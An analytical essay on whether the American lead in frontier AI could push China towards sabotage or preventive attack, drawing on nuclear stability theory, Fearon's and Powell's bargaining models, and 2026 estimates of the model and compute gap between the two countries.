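# Whether an American lead in AI destabilises relations with China, and why Beijing has not responded more sharply

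## The rivalry and what strategic stability means

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence, and the American systems are some months ahead. Several strategists expect this lead to become dangerous if it grows, or if governments come to believe it will. They reason that AI far more capable than people could give its owner military and economic dominance, and that a nuclear-armed rival would act rather than wait for that to happen.

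The best-known version of this forecast appears in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They wrote that some leaders who face a rival's "strategic monopoly" on power may consider sabotage or attacks on data centres. They named a standoff of mutual sabotage threats "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM) and held that the AI powers were already in one in March 2025.

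The technology has since moved towards the condition that worried them. American companies report that their models speed up the research that produces the next models. Yet as of December 2026 nobody has publicly established that China has attacked an American AI project or issued an ultimatum over one. The theories may be wrong, their conditions may not hold yet, or Beijing may be responding in ways that outsiders cannot see. Specialists also disagree about when to expect the danger. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a volume from the American research institute RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, considers whether the worst risks lie in the ambiguous years before human-level AI or in the race itself, and whether such AI would change the nuclear balance at all.

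### The two AI sectors and their vocabulary

In the United States, private companies do the leading work, above all OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They train their models mostly on chips designed by American firms and manufactured by TSMC, a Taiwanese company. They keep the weights of their strongest models secret. Weights are the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model. China's main developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. They publish the weights of many of their models, and American export controls limit the chips they can buy. Companies are more prominent than they were in the early nuclear age, when, as the Modern War Institute at West Point points out, the scientists of the Manhattan Project worked in state-imposed isolation. A government that wants to know what its rival intends to do with AI now has to judge corporate plans as well as official ones.

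"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. "Compute" is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run these models. Both uses matter because a country's strength in AI depends on how good its models are and how many copies it can run. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a large stock of AI agents to a skilled workforce. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them at nearly all such tasks.

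*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes both AGI and frontier AI as moving targets, noting that people once thought a computer able to win at chess would be intelligent, but called it programming when one did win. This complicates deterrence, because a government cannot easily threaten to act when its rival crosses a line if the two would disagree about where the line is.

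### Where the idea of stability comes from

American nuclear strategists of the late 1950s worried about a war that neither superpower wanted. In the economist Thomas Schelling's classic example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other may be thinking the same.

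In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether such fear could feed on itself between two rational players. In his model, published in 1960 in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), peace is worth 1 to each side, simultaneous attack 0, a successful surprise attack *h*, and suffering one −*h*. Each side also has a fixed chance, *P*, of attacking when it should not, through error or irrationality. Holding back is the better choice as long as the other side's *P* is below 1 − *h*.

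If *h* is 0.5 and each side has a 20% chance of attacking by mistake, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking is worth 0.4, so both hold back. At 80%, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.1, so both attack. Schelling had expected a spiral but did not find one. In this model, fear either doesn't change the decision or makes war certain. He could produce a gradual spiral only by adding something to the model, such as nervousness, or a warning system that each side makes more sensitive as danger rises, which causes more false alarms.

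If *h*, the gain from surprise, rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the highest chance of a mistaken attack that the two sides can tolerate falls from 50% to 10%. A technology that makes a first strike more effective would raise *h* even if neither government became more hostile, and AI might turn out to be such a technology.

Nuclear powers keep the gain from a surprise attack low by maintaining a secure second strike, meaning forces that can survive a first strike and retaliate. RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, warned against confusing this with having as many weapons as the enemy. Large forces that an enemy can destroy on the ground deter very little. Schelling compared the problem to a gunfight in the Old West. Either man could kill the other, which made shooting first attractive. If both had been sure of living long enough to shoot back with steady aim,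 shooting first would have gained them nothing.

He also worked through an example in which a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one on the ground. If the defender has 200 missiles, the attacker must fire a little over 200 to leave fewer than 100. Against 400 it needs more than 800, and against 800 more than 2,400. Two large arsenals can therefore be safer than two small ones, contrary to what most advocates of disarmament assumed. The example also suggests why a country with a small nuclear force might be particularly uneasy about a rival's technical progress.

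By the end of the Cold War this reasoning had become official policy. The joint statement of 1 June 1990 (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990) committed Washington and Moscow to seek agreements that would "improve survivability" and "remove incentives for a nuclear first strike". They agreed to favour weapons that could survive an attack and to put fewer warheads on each missile, since a missile with many warheads is a tempting target. They also promised measures against war by accident, miscalculation or "unexpected technological breakthrough", a phrase that would cover a breakthrough in AI although it was not written specifically about AI.

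### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

Strategic stability is a condition in which rival powers have little incentive to strike first in a confrontation (crisis stability) or to race to build up forces or capabilities (arms-race stability). Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, gives historical cases of each failing.

Soviet war plans in the 1960s show poor crisis stability. They relied entirely on pre-empting an American attack, partly because Moscow was convinced that Washington also planned to strike first. Early American plans did lean heavily towards pre-emption. Acton's example of arms-race instability comes from 1962. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had been content with a modest long-range nuclear force until he learned that the Americans had examined a first-strike plan during the Berlin crisis in summer 1961. The news helped push him to begin a major build-up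 and send missiles to Cuba.

Acton regards these as one phenomenon on different timescales. A government that fears for its forces can fire them within minutes, put them on alert within hours, move them within months or build more over years. On 18 October 1969, during a border crisis with the Soviet Union, Chinese Defence Minister Lin Biao put the country's nuclear forces on alert because he feared an imminent Soviet attack. The timescales matter for judging Beijing's behaviour now, because a government alarmed by an American lead in AI may build more forces rather than attack, and the effect may take years to show.

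The concept of strategic stability has its critics. Edward Warner, who represented the US defense secretary at the New START arms talks with Russia, observed that people use the term in three broad senses, from the narrow nuclear one to general international harmony. Acton, who cites him, also reported that many Chinese writers doubted whether it applied to relations with the United States, because for them stability implied a rough balance of power that did not exist. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* objects that in July 1961, while Schelling was helping to develop the theory of stability, he also advised President Kennedy on how to use nuclear weapons over Berlin to frighten the Soviet leadership into backing down. The essay attributes this contradiction to American aims, because a country that had promised to defend West Berlin, deep inside enemy territory, could not be wholly satisfied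 with mutual vulnerability. The United States has allies and partners close to China today, so some of the same temptation to seek an edge remains.

### The security dilemma

A lead can alarm a rival even when the leader means no harm. Jervis (1978) explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy to protect its shipping, but any navy strong enough for that could also threaten German trade and colonies, whatever Britain intended.

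Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether others can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. The dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage and nobody can tell the difference.

AI seems to do badly on the second condition, since the same model can help a hospital or a cyberattack. But Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a dedicated project to build superintelligence would be clearly distinguishable from civilian AI, and that an agreement not to build one could therefore be verified. Their argument fits a secret state project better than it fits the current industry, in which companies sell their most capable general-purpose models to the public and use the same models for research.

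Jervis also explains why some states can be relaxed about a rival. A country that can survive being cheated or surprised has time to see what its rival does next. He recalls the American argument over the hydrogen bomb, in which opponents of a crash programme thought the country had a wide enough margin of safety to tolerate a Soviet lead, while supporters said that if the Soviets got there first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". Much of the disagreement about how China should regard an American lead in AI is likewise about whether China could safely tolerate one.

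### Preventive and preemptive attack

A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger, while a preemptive attack responds to a strike that the attacker thinks is imminent. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Soviet war plans in the 1960s, by contrast, were preemptive.

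Jervis quotes Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, calling preventive war suicide "from fear of death", but also saying that no government would let the enemy choose the moment if it thought war was inevitable.

Writers on AI often blur the distinction between preemptive and preventive strikes. Katzke and Futerman call a strike on an unfinished superintelligence project "preemptive", but it would usually be called preventive, because its purpose would be to stop a future shift in power and no American attack need be imminent. The difference affects how tensions could be reduced. Better warning systems and hidden missiles reduce the pressure to preempt, but they may do little to reassure a government that fears it will be weaker in five years.

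### Motive, opportunity and belief

An AI lead raises three separate questions: whether it gives a state a motive to attack, whether it gives that state an opportunity, and what leaders believe. Writers on AI and war often establish the answer to one and assume the answers to the others.

The weaker power has a motive to attack if it expects waiting to leave it much worse off than attacking would. Katzke and Futerman argue that this requires AI to produce a sudden leap in military capability that also undermines nuclear retaliation. If the gains come gradually, rivals can build their own systems and roughly keep pace. The Modern War Institute notes that general-purpose technologies such as electricity took years or decades to spread through economies, which suggests the gains from AI will be gradual too, though AI that speeds up its own development could be an exception.

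Opportunity depends on whether an attack would work and whether the attacker would accept the consequences. China would have to disable enough American computing power to erase the lead without starting a war that harmed China more than the lead did. Katzke and Futerman think a government might gamble that a limited cyber or conventional strike would stay limited. The leading side could also gain an opportunity, for instance if AI enabled it to find the other's missile launchers and submarines. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash consider whether AGI could tempt states to fight either to secure its advantages for themselves or to deny them to rivals.

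Stability also depends on what leaders believe. "Decision makers act in terms of the vulnerability they feel", Jervis wrote, and what they feel can differ from their actual situation. Beijing would not react to a decisive American lead it had not noticed, but it could react strongly to a harmless one that looked decisive. After the first Soviet atomic test, American and British aircraft collected radioactive traces of it on paper filters, and even then some senior officials in Washington refused to believe it. The Modern War Institute doubts that there will be comparable evidence of the first superintelligence.

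Katzke and Futerman hold that a race to superintelligence carries a serious risk of war unless the rival does not grasp what is at stake, the project stays secret, or the rival thinks it can win. A rival that does not grasp the stakes does not believe it has a reason to attack. Secrecy has the same effect and also removes the opportunity, since nobody can bomb a data centre they have not found. A rival that expects to win has much less motive. Showing that a rival has a motive is therefore not enough to predict an attack, and the absence of an attack is weak evidence that the motive is missing.

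### What would count as a sharper response

A "sharper response" means an act that harms the United States or its partners in order to slow, stop or bargain over American frontier AI. The mildest form is economic coercion, in which Beijing could withhold materials or close its market to American firms until Washington changed its AI policy. An ultimatum over a particular project or capability would go further.

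Sabotage is a further step. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a ladder that starts with cyberattacks and the poisoning of models (corrupting them so that they fail or misbehave) and, in extreme cases, reaches the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. The top rung is open military force against American territory or against Taiwan and its chip factories.

Developing domestic chips, training rival models and ordinary spying do not qualify, because they are not attempts to force the United States to change course. They may still close the gap, and Washington may resent them.

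Real cases will be harder to classify than this suggests. A ban on mineral exports could be a response to tariffs, chip controls or AI, and Beijing may prefer not to say which. Covert sabotage is even harder to identify, because a training run can fail for many reasons and a company that discovered foreign interference might keep quiet about it. Even if no attack has been publicly confirmed, one may have taken place.

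## How large the American lead is and how well Beijing can see it

In late 2026, published estimates of the American lead in model quality ran from about two months to about nine. The gap in compute is much wider. Neither measure shows how good the best American models are, because the companies have not released them.

### The gap in months

The newest estimate, dated 3 December, puts the strongest open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind closed models. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts from the date when a publicly available closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, first reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on an index that tracks progress over several years. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it had grown by a day every day since because no better open-weight model had appeared. According to EconoTimes'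 *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), Moonshot had launched the model on 23 October, which would make the gap 52 days. The gap for this one model is therefore about two or three months, depending on which date is used.

Open-weight models look further behind on harder tests. Artificial Analysis (2026), the benchmarking firm behind the index, revised its separate main index in October so that 60% of the score comes from tests with private questions or hidden answers. In the old version, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader. In the new one, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. Developers cannot train on questions they have never seen, so the public tests may have overstated how capable open-weight models are. But the firm also replaced some of the tests, which could account for part of the change. Kimi K3.1 Pro still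 beat every American model on one coding test, but it scored 34% on a set of scientific research tasks, compared with 63% for the best American model.

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into a single score. By its measure, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and early 2026, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. For open-weight models since January 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, or 8 points. The four-month and 8-point figures are hard to reconcile, because Epoch AI also found that the best models gain 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points is nearly seven months of progress.

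The lag is hard to measure partly because scores rise in jumps as new models are released. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 more than eight months earlier. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains that counting from the next model above understates the lag and counting from the one below overstates it, so it favours comparing smooth trend lines. The margins of error are also wide. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, a model OpenAI released three days after Kimi K2.6.

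The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), compares the best publicly released American and Chinese models on benchmarks it chooses itself. In April it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the best American ones.

That estimate soon became outdated. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, and the next day Axios reported in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) that the six-to-12-month lead that had comforted American policymakers might have collapsed. One popular chatbot ranking placed Kimi K3 above the model that had been Anthropic's flagship until June. Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. Chow's newspaper, the *South China Morning Post*, belongs to Alibaba, one of the developers concerned.

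On 23 July the British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published much less flattering results in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave the model 41 real software flaws to exploit. It never gained full control of the target program, while the leading American models did so in 20 cases on average. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that its overall score on the test was 32%, against an average of 76% for the top American models. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the American models step 28.5. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so they were measuring what the models could do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

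Measured in months, the gap in hacking ability looks similar to the longer estimates of the general gap. UK AISI put open-weight models four to seven months behind in mid-2026, down from six to ten months in earlier tests. In October, Barry estimated that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

Chinese developers do not always exaggerate their results. Moonshot reported 65.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro on the coding test where it came first, and Artificial Analysis measured 67.2%. The Chinese press tends to give the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7%, citing Stanford University's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%, the lowest on record. Such percentages are a poor guide to how far behind Chinese models are in time, and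 they depend heavily on the index used. Kimi K3.1 Pro is 8% below the leader on the index that Raschka used and 21% below on Artificial Analysis's main index.

American commentators give longer estimates. Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November that the lead was six to nine months. Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on copying could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. For released models, three to nine months is a fair range, with the lead in coding near the bottom and the lead in hacking nearer the top.

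### Compute and the speed of research

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Freedom Frequency puts the ratio at roughly seven. Nobody can count the chips in China exactly, partly because some arrive illegally. In *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) described trade data suggesting that smugglers had moved $3 billion worth of chips through Malaysia.

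The gap between individual companies is smaller. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. For that ratio and the nine-to-one national ratio both to hold, the Chinese lab must have a share of its country's compute about 2.6 times as large as the American lab's share. American compute is widely spread. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, or 7–10% each on average. If the two countries held all the world's compute in a nine-to-one ratio, China would have 10%. A single Chinese project that used the whole country's supply might therefore have roughly matched one of those three companies, but only if China shut down every other use of AI.

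More compute speeds up research, but less than proportionally. Parrack estimates that a lab with 3.5 times as much compute as another does research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. This is consistent with research speed rising with the square root of compute, since the square root of 3.5 is 1.87. A lab with more chips can run more experiments at once, but it often needs the result of one before it can design the next, and teams working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work.

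The square root is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. If speed equals compute raised to the power *a*, the American lab works 3.5^*a* times as fast as the Chinese lab. With a square root (*a* = 0.5), it works 1.87 times as fast, so it does in one year what takes the Chinese lab 1.87 years. If both labs started level, the American lab would be about 10 months ahead at the end of the year.

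| Power *a* | Research speed with 3.5 times the compute | Lead gained in a year from a level start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.65 times | 8 months |
| 0.5 | 1.87 times | 10 months |
| 0.8 | 2.72 times | 21 months |
| 1 (no loss) | 3.5 times | 30 months |

The American lead has averaged seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, and UK AISI measured a narrowing gap in hacking. But the lead should have grown by most of a year every year if compute were all that mattered. Perhaps the American labs' advantage in compute was smaller in earlier years, or they used more of their compute to serve customers. It seems more likely that Chinese labs do not have to discover everything for themselves.

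The compute gap also matters after the research is done, when the chips are used to run models. Parrack considers a case where China puts half its compute into research and the United States matches that amount. If China has 1 unit of compute in total and the United States has 9, China has 0.5 left to run AI workers and the United States has 8.5, or 17 times as much. The United States would have this advantage even if the two countries' models were equally good.

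### How a follower catches up

Distillation is training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. A company buys ordinary access to a rival's model, sends it a very large number of tasks, and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This saves the company much of the cost of working out how to get such answers itself.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and The Decoder noted that the poor hacking results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 fit the accusation. American companies block many requests for help with hacking, so a company copying their models would collect few good examples. Moonshot could also have got these results by putting more effort into coding and chat than into hacking. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter, expects "distillation attacks" and access to compute to decide who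 leads in 2028.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

Theft could close the gap much faster. A thief could even take the weights of an unreleased model. Parrack calls the lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it overnight, and cites RAND's finding that the labs are not on course to keep out a determined state. A thief would still need chips to run the model on a large scale, so the compute gap would remain. Stolen research methods might be worth more in the long run, because they would also help to train the next model.

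Much knowledge spreads between labs without theft. Epoch AI says it spreads through gossip between researchers, staff changing employers and labs reconstructing methods from public information. Once one lab has shown that something is possible, others are more willing to put effort into it. Companies publish less than they used to, but according to Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, most frontier labs in both countries probably already understand the general technical measures that companies now withhold. Open-weight models also spread abilities, but American ones currently offer China little. The best of them, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months behind China's Kimi K3.1 Pro in Raschka's comparison, so Chinese developers have more to learn from each other's models.

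Pilz, Heim and Brown explain why this copying need not eliminate a lead. As chips and algorithms improve, the cost of reaching a given performance level falls and more developers can afford it, but the same improvements let the developer with the most compute reach higher performance. That fits the record since 2023, in which Chinese developers have kept matching American scores on Epoch AI's index some months later but have not taken first place.

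### What could widen the lead

The American lead could widen if AI took over the research. IFP, an American policy institute, reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 claiming that the companies were close to fully automating AI research and development. At present a lab can buy more chips but cannot quickly hire thousands more good researchers. With full automation, chips would do the researchers' work as well as run the experiments, so the power *a* in the table would probably rise. Better models would then do better research, which would produce still better models, a process called recursive self-improvement. A lab with 3.5 times the compute could pull away unless its rival kept copying its work.

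Epoch AI published an argument that the usual forecasts of runaway AI progress leave out a limit on its speed, which is how quickly we learn to use more research effort at once. A million AI researchers waiting for the same experiment to finish would not achieve much more than a thousand. If this is right, an explosion in technology is still possible, but its timing is harder to predict.

Faster progress also makes each month of lead a larger gap in capability. Epoch AI found that its index rose 14 points a year with reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and 6 points a year with other models. A seven-month lead is therefore a gap of about 8 points at the faster rate and 3.5 at the slower one.

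Delays in China would have a similar effect. EconoTimes reported that American limits on advanced computing could stretch the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year or longer.

### The lead that Beijing can see

All the estimates in months compare released models. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones. If American companies hold their best models back for longer than Chinese companies do, the real lead exceeds the public one by the difference between the two delays. For example, if the public lead is three months, and American companies hold models back for five months and Chinese companies for one, the real lead is seven months. These delays are hypothetical; outsiders do not know the actual ones in either country.

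The lead visible to the public can shrink while the real lead grows. Parrack notes that OpenAI cancelled a release in September over safety concerns. While an American company withholds a model, Chinese developers keep catching up with the last one it released, so the gap narrows on every public index. *America First* argues that slower public releases do not necessarily mean much slower progress inside the labs.

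Beijing has other evidence. Large data centres are hard to hide, and Chinese analysts should be able to infer from the compute gap alone that American labs can do more research than Chinese labs can. Many researchers from China work in the American labs, and Chinese intelligence may know things that aren't in any index. The percentages in *China Daily* are a poor guide to what the leadership believes, since a state newspaper has reason to report good news whatever officials think in private.

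For now, secrecy probably helps keep relations calm. A government that thinks it is 3% behind and gaining has little reason to risk a war over the difference. Such a government would not meet Katzke and Futerman's condition that a rival must grasp what is at stake. Chinese officials would also face less pressure at home to respond to a gap that Chinese newspapers describe as closing.

The risk is that Beijing will discover the larger gap all at once. It would then have fewer mild options than if it had watched the lead grow and responded gradually, by building chips or training more engineers. It might also wonder what else it had missed. Khrushchev's reaction to news of American first-strike planning is an uncomfortable precedent. Opinion can swing quickly even when the models are public. Within about a week in July 2026, Washington heard that its lead had vanished and then that Kimi K3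 was far behind at hacking. "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on", Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute told Chow.

Partial secrecy may be more destabilising than either full secrecy or openness. Beijing can now read that stronger American models exist, but not what they can do. A cautious military planner would probably assume the worst, and Washington would find it hard to prove that a hidden model was less capable than Beijing feared. But uncertainty could also restrain an attacker who did not know whether destroying a particular data centre would remove the lead.

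## How a foreseen shift in power can make an attack rational

Even if Beijing concluded that a much larger American lead was coming, that alone would not explain a decision to attack. War destroys things that both sides want, so both governments would do better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement a war would lead to.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked why governments sometimes fail to strike a bargain that would avoid war. Imagine that one country would win a war over some territory 70% of the time, and that the war would cost each side a tenth of what the territory is worth. Fighting is worth 60% of the territory to the stronger country and 20% to the weaker one, so both would prefer any split that gives the stronger country between 60% and 80%. Showing that a state could gain from a war is therefore not enough to explain why it fought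 one. Fearon similarly argued that the security dilemma explains why states arm but not why they fail to strike a bargain.

Fearon found two explanations for war that hold even when leaders are sensible and expect to bear its costs. One is private information. Each government knows more than its rival about its own strength and resolve and has a reason to exaggerate them, so the two may disagree about what split would be fair. The other is a commitment problem, in which both sides can see a deal that beats war, but at least one would later have an incentive to break it. Fearon also considered disputes over indivisible goods, such as a throne, but found this explanation less convincing because states can usually offer something else in compensation.

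### The promise that a rising state cannot make

Fearon treats preventive war as a commitment problem. To avoid an attack while it is weak, a rising state would promise to make moderate demands later. But once it is strong, it will do better by demanding more, and no court or police force can hold it to its word. The declining state foresees this and may prefer to fight while its chances are good.

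In this account, the two governments understand each other's aims and both correctly foresee how power will shift, so better intelligence would not help them. Neither is unusually aggressive. The declining state fears, in Fearon's words, "the peace it will have to accept" when its rival is stronger, even if it does not expect an invasion.

His main example is 1914. German leaders ran a serious risk of a general war partly because they feared the growth of Russian military power. Even without attacking, a stronger Russia could have pressed harder in the Balkans, and Austria-Hungary's leaders thought this might break up their empire. Russia had reason to promise restraint in exchange for peace. But everyone knew that Austria would have to put up with a more assertive Russia once Russia was strong, so the promise was not worth making.

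The declining state also has a commitment problem of its own. If it could commit now to fighting next year rather than giving in to new demands, its rival would gain nothing from growing stronger, and the declining state would not need to fight this year. But that commitment isn't credible, because next year giving in will be better for it than fighting.

### A worked example

Two states dispute a prize worth 1 a year. Each values next year's prize at 0.9 times this year's, so holding the prize forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. The declining state would win a war today with probability 0.4. The winner keeps the prize for good, and the declining state loses *d* from the fighting whether or not it wins. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.4 × 10 − *d*, or 4 − *d*, to the declining state.

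By next year the declining state's chance of winning will have fallen by *s*. From then on the rising state has to offer only what its rival could get by fighting, which is 10(0.4 − *s*) − *d*, or nothing at all if that figure is negative. The most it can do to buy peace today is to hand over the whole of this year's prize. So peace is worth at most:

1 + 0.9 × max(0, 10(0.4 − *s*) − *d*)

If *s* is 0.05, the declining state never attacks. When *d* is below 3.5, fighting is worth 4 − *d*, and peace can be worth up to 4.15 − 0.9*d*, which is always more. When *d* is higher, fighting is worth at most 0.5, while peace can still be worth 1. If *s* is 0.2, the declining state attacks whenever *d* is below 3. The rising state would give up more to prevent this, but it has only one year's prize to offer, and the declining state doesn't believe its promises about later years.

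The table shows what happens when *d* is 1.

| Coming fall in the chance of winning | Fighting now | Best available peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points, next year | 3 | 3.25 | Peace |
| 20 points, next year | 3 | 1.9 | Attack |
| 20 points, spread evenly over four years | 3 | 3.25 | Peace |
| 20 points next year, with a probability of 25% | 3 | 3.25 | Peace |
| 20 points next year, with a probability of 50% | 3 | 2.8 | Attack |

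If the declining state loses 20 points over four years instead of one, it ends up just as weak, but the decline does not cause a war. Each year's loss is small enough for the rising state to compensate the declining state out of that year's prize. At this cost of war, the two can avoid fighting as long as the fall in any single year is no more than about 8 points.

If the shift is uncertain and happens with probability *q*, peace is worth 3.7 − 1.8*q* to the declining state. Fighting is worth 3, so the state attacks only if *q* is above about 0.39. This assumes that it has to decide before it knows whether the shift will happen. A state that could watch its rival closely and still act in time would often do better to wait.

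The example makes one change to Fearon's formula. It adds a floor of zero to what the declining state receives later, because a state can always give in rather than fight a war that it expects to make things worse. Without the floor, the declining state would attack at any cost up to 12, which is more than the entire prize is worth.

### Speed and cost

Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) gives the general rule that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides save by not fighting. If both sides care a great deal about the future and war destroys a tenth of what they are fighting over, the declining state's chance of winning has to fall by more than 11 percentage points in a single period to cause a war. The fall has to exceed 25 points if war destroys a fifth, and no fall is large enough if it destroys half.

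Powell's thresholds rise faster with the cost of war than those in the worked example, partly because he lets the declining state make the offers and so keep everything saved by avoiding war. Nuclear retaliation could easily destroy more than half of anything Washington and Beijing might dispute. A preventive attack would then make sense only to a government that thought it could keep the fighting limited.

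Few ordinary changes in national power are fast enough to meet Powell's condition. Monteiro and Debs (2018) observe in *An Economic Theory of War* that economic growth very rarely causes large and rapid shifts. China's growth greatly changed its balance of power with the United States over decades, but the change in any one year was modest. AI that rapidly improved itself might shift power fast enough, which is why the dispute over recursive self-improvement matters so much here.

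Powell showed that the same rule covers preemptive attacks. A state that decides to go on talking gives its rival the chance to strike first, which is itself a sudden shift in power. In Fearon's version, where each side would win 60% of the time by attacking first and 40% of the time if attacked, no peaceful split is stable if their combined costs of war are less than a fifth of the prize. Fearon doubts that incentives to strike first have often caused wars by themselves. Even in July 1914, when European leaders had extreme views about the advantage of moving first, they worried about it only late in the crisis. He thinks these incentives are more likely to make other disputes harder to settle.

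The rule also applies to bargaining over sources of strength, as Czechoslovakia was in 1938. A country that gives them up is weaker in the next round of bargaining and may have to give up more. Compute could be another such source of strength. If China accepted a permanent limit on its AI chips in exchange for something, it would have less to bargain with when the United States next made a demand.

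Powell describes another route to war that doesn't require a sudden shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a state may decide that it would lose less by fighting one war to remove the threat than by paying for deterrence indefinitely. An AI race that forced China to keep rebuilding its nuclear forces could add to this pressure, although the spending would have to be enormous to compare with the losses from a war against the United States.

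He also argues that learning more about a rival can make war more likely. In 1938 British officials were unsure how far Hitler's ambitions went, and they made concessions. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, they became increasingly confident that they could not satisfy him and stopped making concessions. So Beijing would not necessarily be calmer if it knew exactly what American companies had built. It might learn that the lead was harmless or that it was as large as the pessimists feared.

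### Four things a government would have to weigh

Burdette and Demelash applied this body of theory to AGI in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (RAND, 2025). They set out four variables and applied them to three scenarios. Clark (2025), one of Anthropic's founders, quotes the list in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*: the expected shift in the balance of power, the effectiveness of different ways of preventing it, their costs, and "perceptions of the inevitability of conflict".

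The expected shift corresponds to *s* and *q* in the example, but how long it lasts also matters. Slow adoption of AI would lower the risk here too. Because Chinese developers have so far caught up with American models within months, Beijing could reasonably regard each American advance as temporary. It would have much more to fear from a lead that grew faster than others could catch up.

Achieving a lasting result would be harder for an attacker than in the example, where the winner of the war keeps the prize for good. An attack on data centres might only delay American progress, because the engineers would still know how to build the models and the company would probably have copies of the weights elsewhere. American compute is also spread across several companies. An attacker would have to estimate how many months of delay it would gain and whether it could catch up in that time. A short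 delay might be worthwhile if China was about to draw level anyway, but it would achieve little if the United States could rebuild faster than China could advance.

The consequences for the attacker include retaliation, lost trade and the reaction of other countries, and they vary greatly with the method. A covert cyberattack might do the attacker very little harm if nobody traced it, while a missile strike on American soil would risk nuclear war. Preventive action is therefore more likely to begin with sabotage, the threat MAIM relies on, than with open war.

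The fourth variable is what the rival would do with its strength. A government that thinks war is coming anyway has little to lose by starting it at a time of its choosing, and so does one that expects its rival to make intolerable demands. Fearon's model makes the pessimistic assumption that the rising state always takes everything it can get. Real states sometimes ask for less. The United States did not use its atomic monopoly after 1945 to dictate terms to everyone else, though it is hard to say how much this would reassure Chinese leaders. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that American promises of restraint could work without being fully believed, as long as they kept rivals' alarm below the level at which they would attack. In the example, that would mean lowering *q* from 0.5 to just under 0.39.

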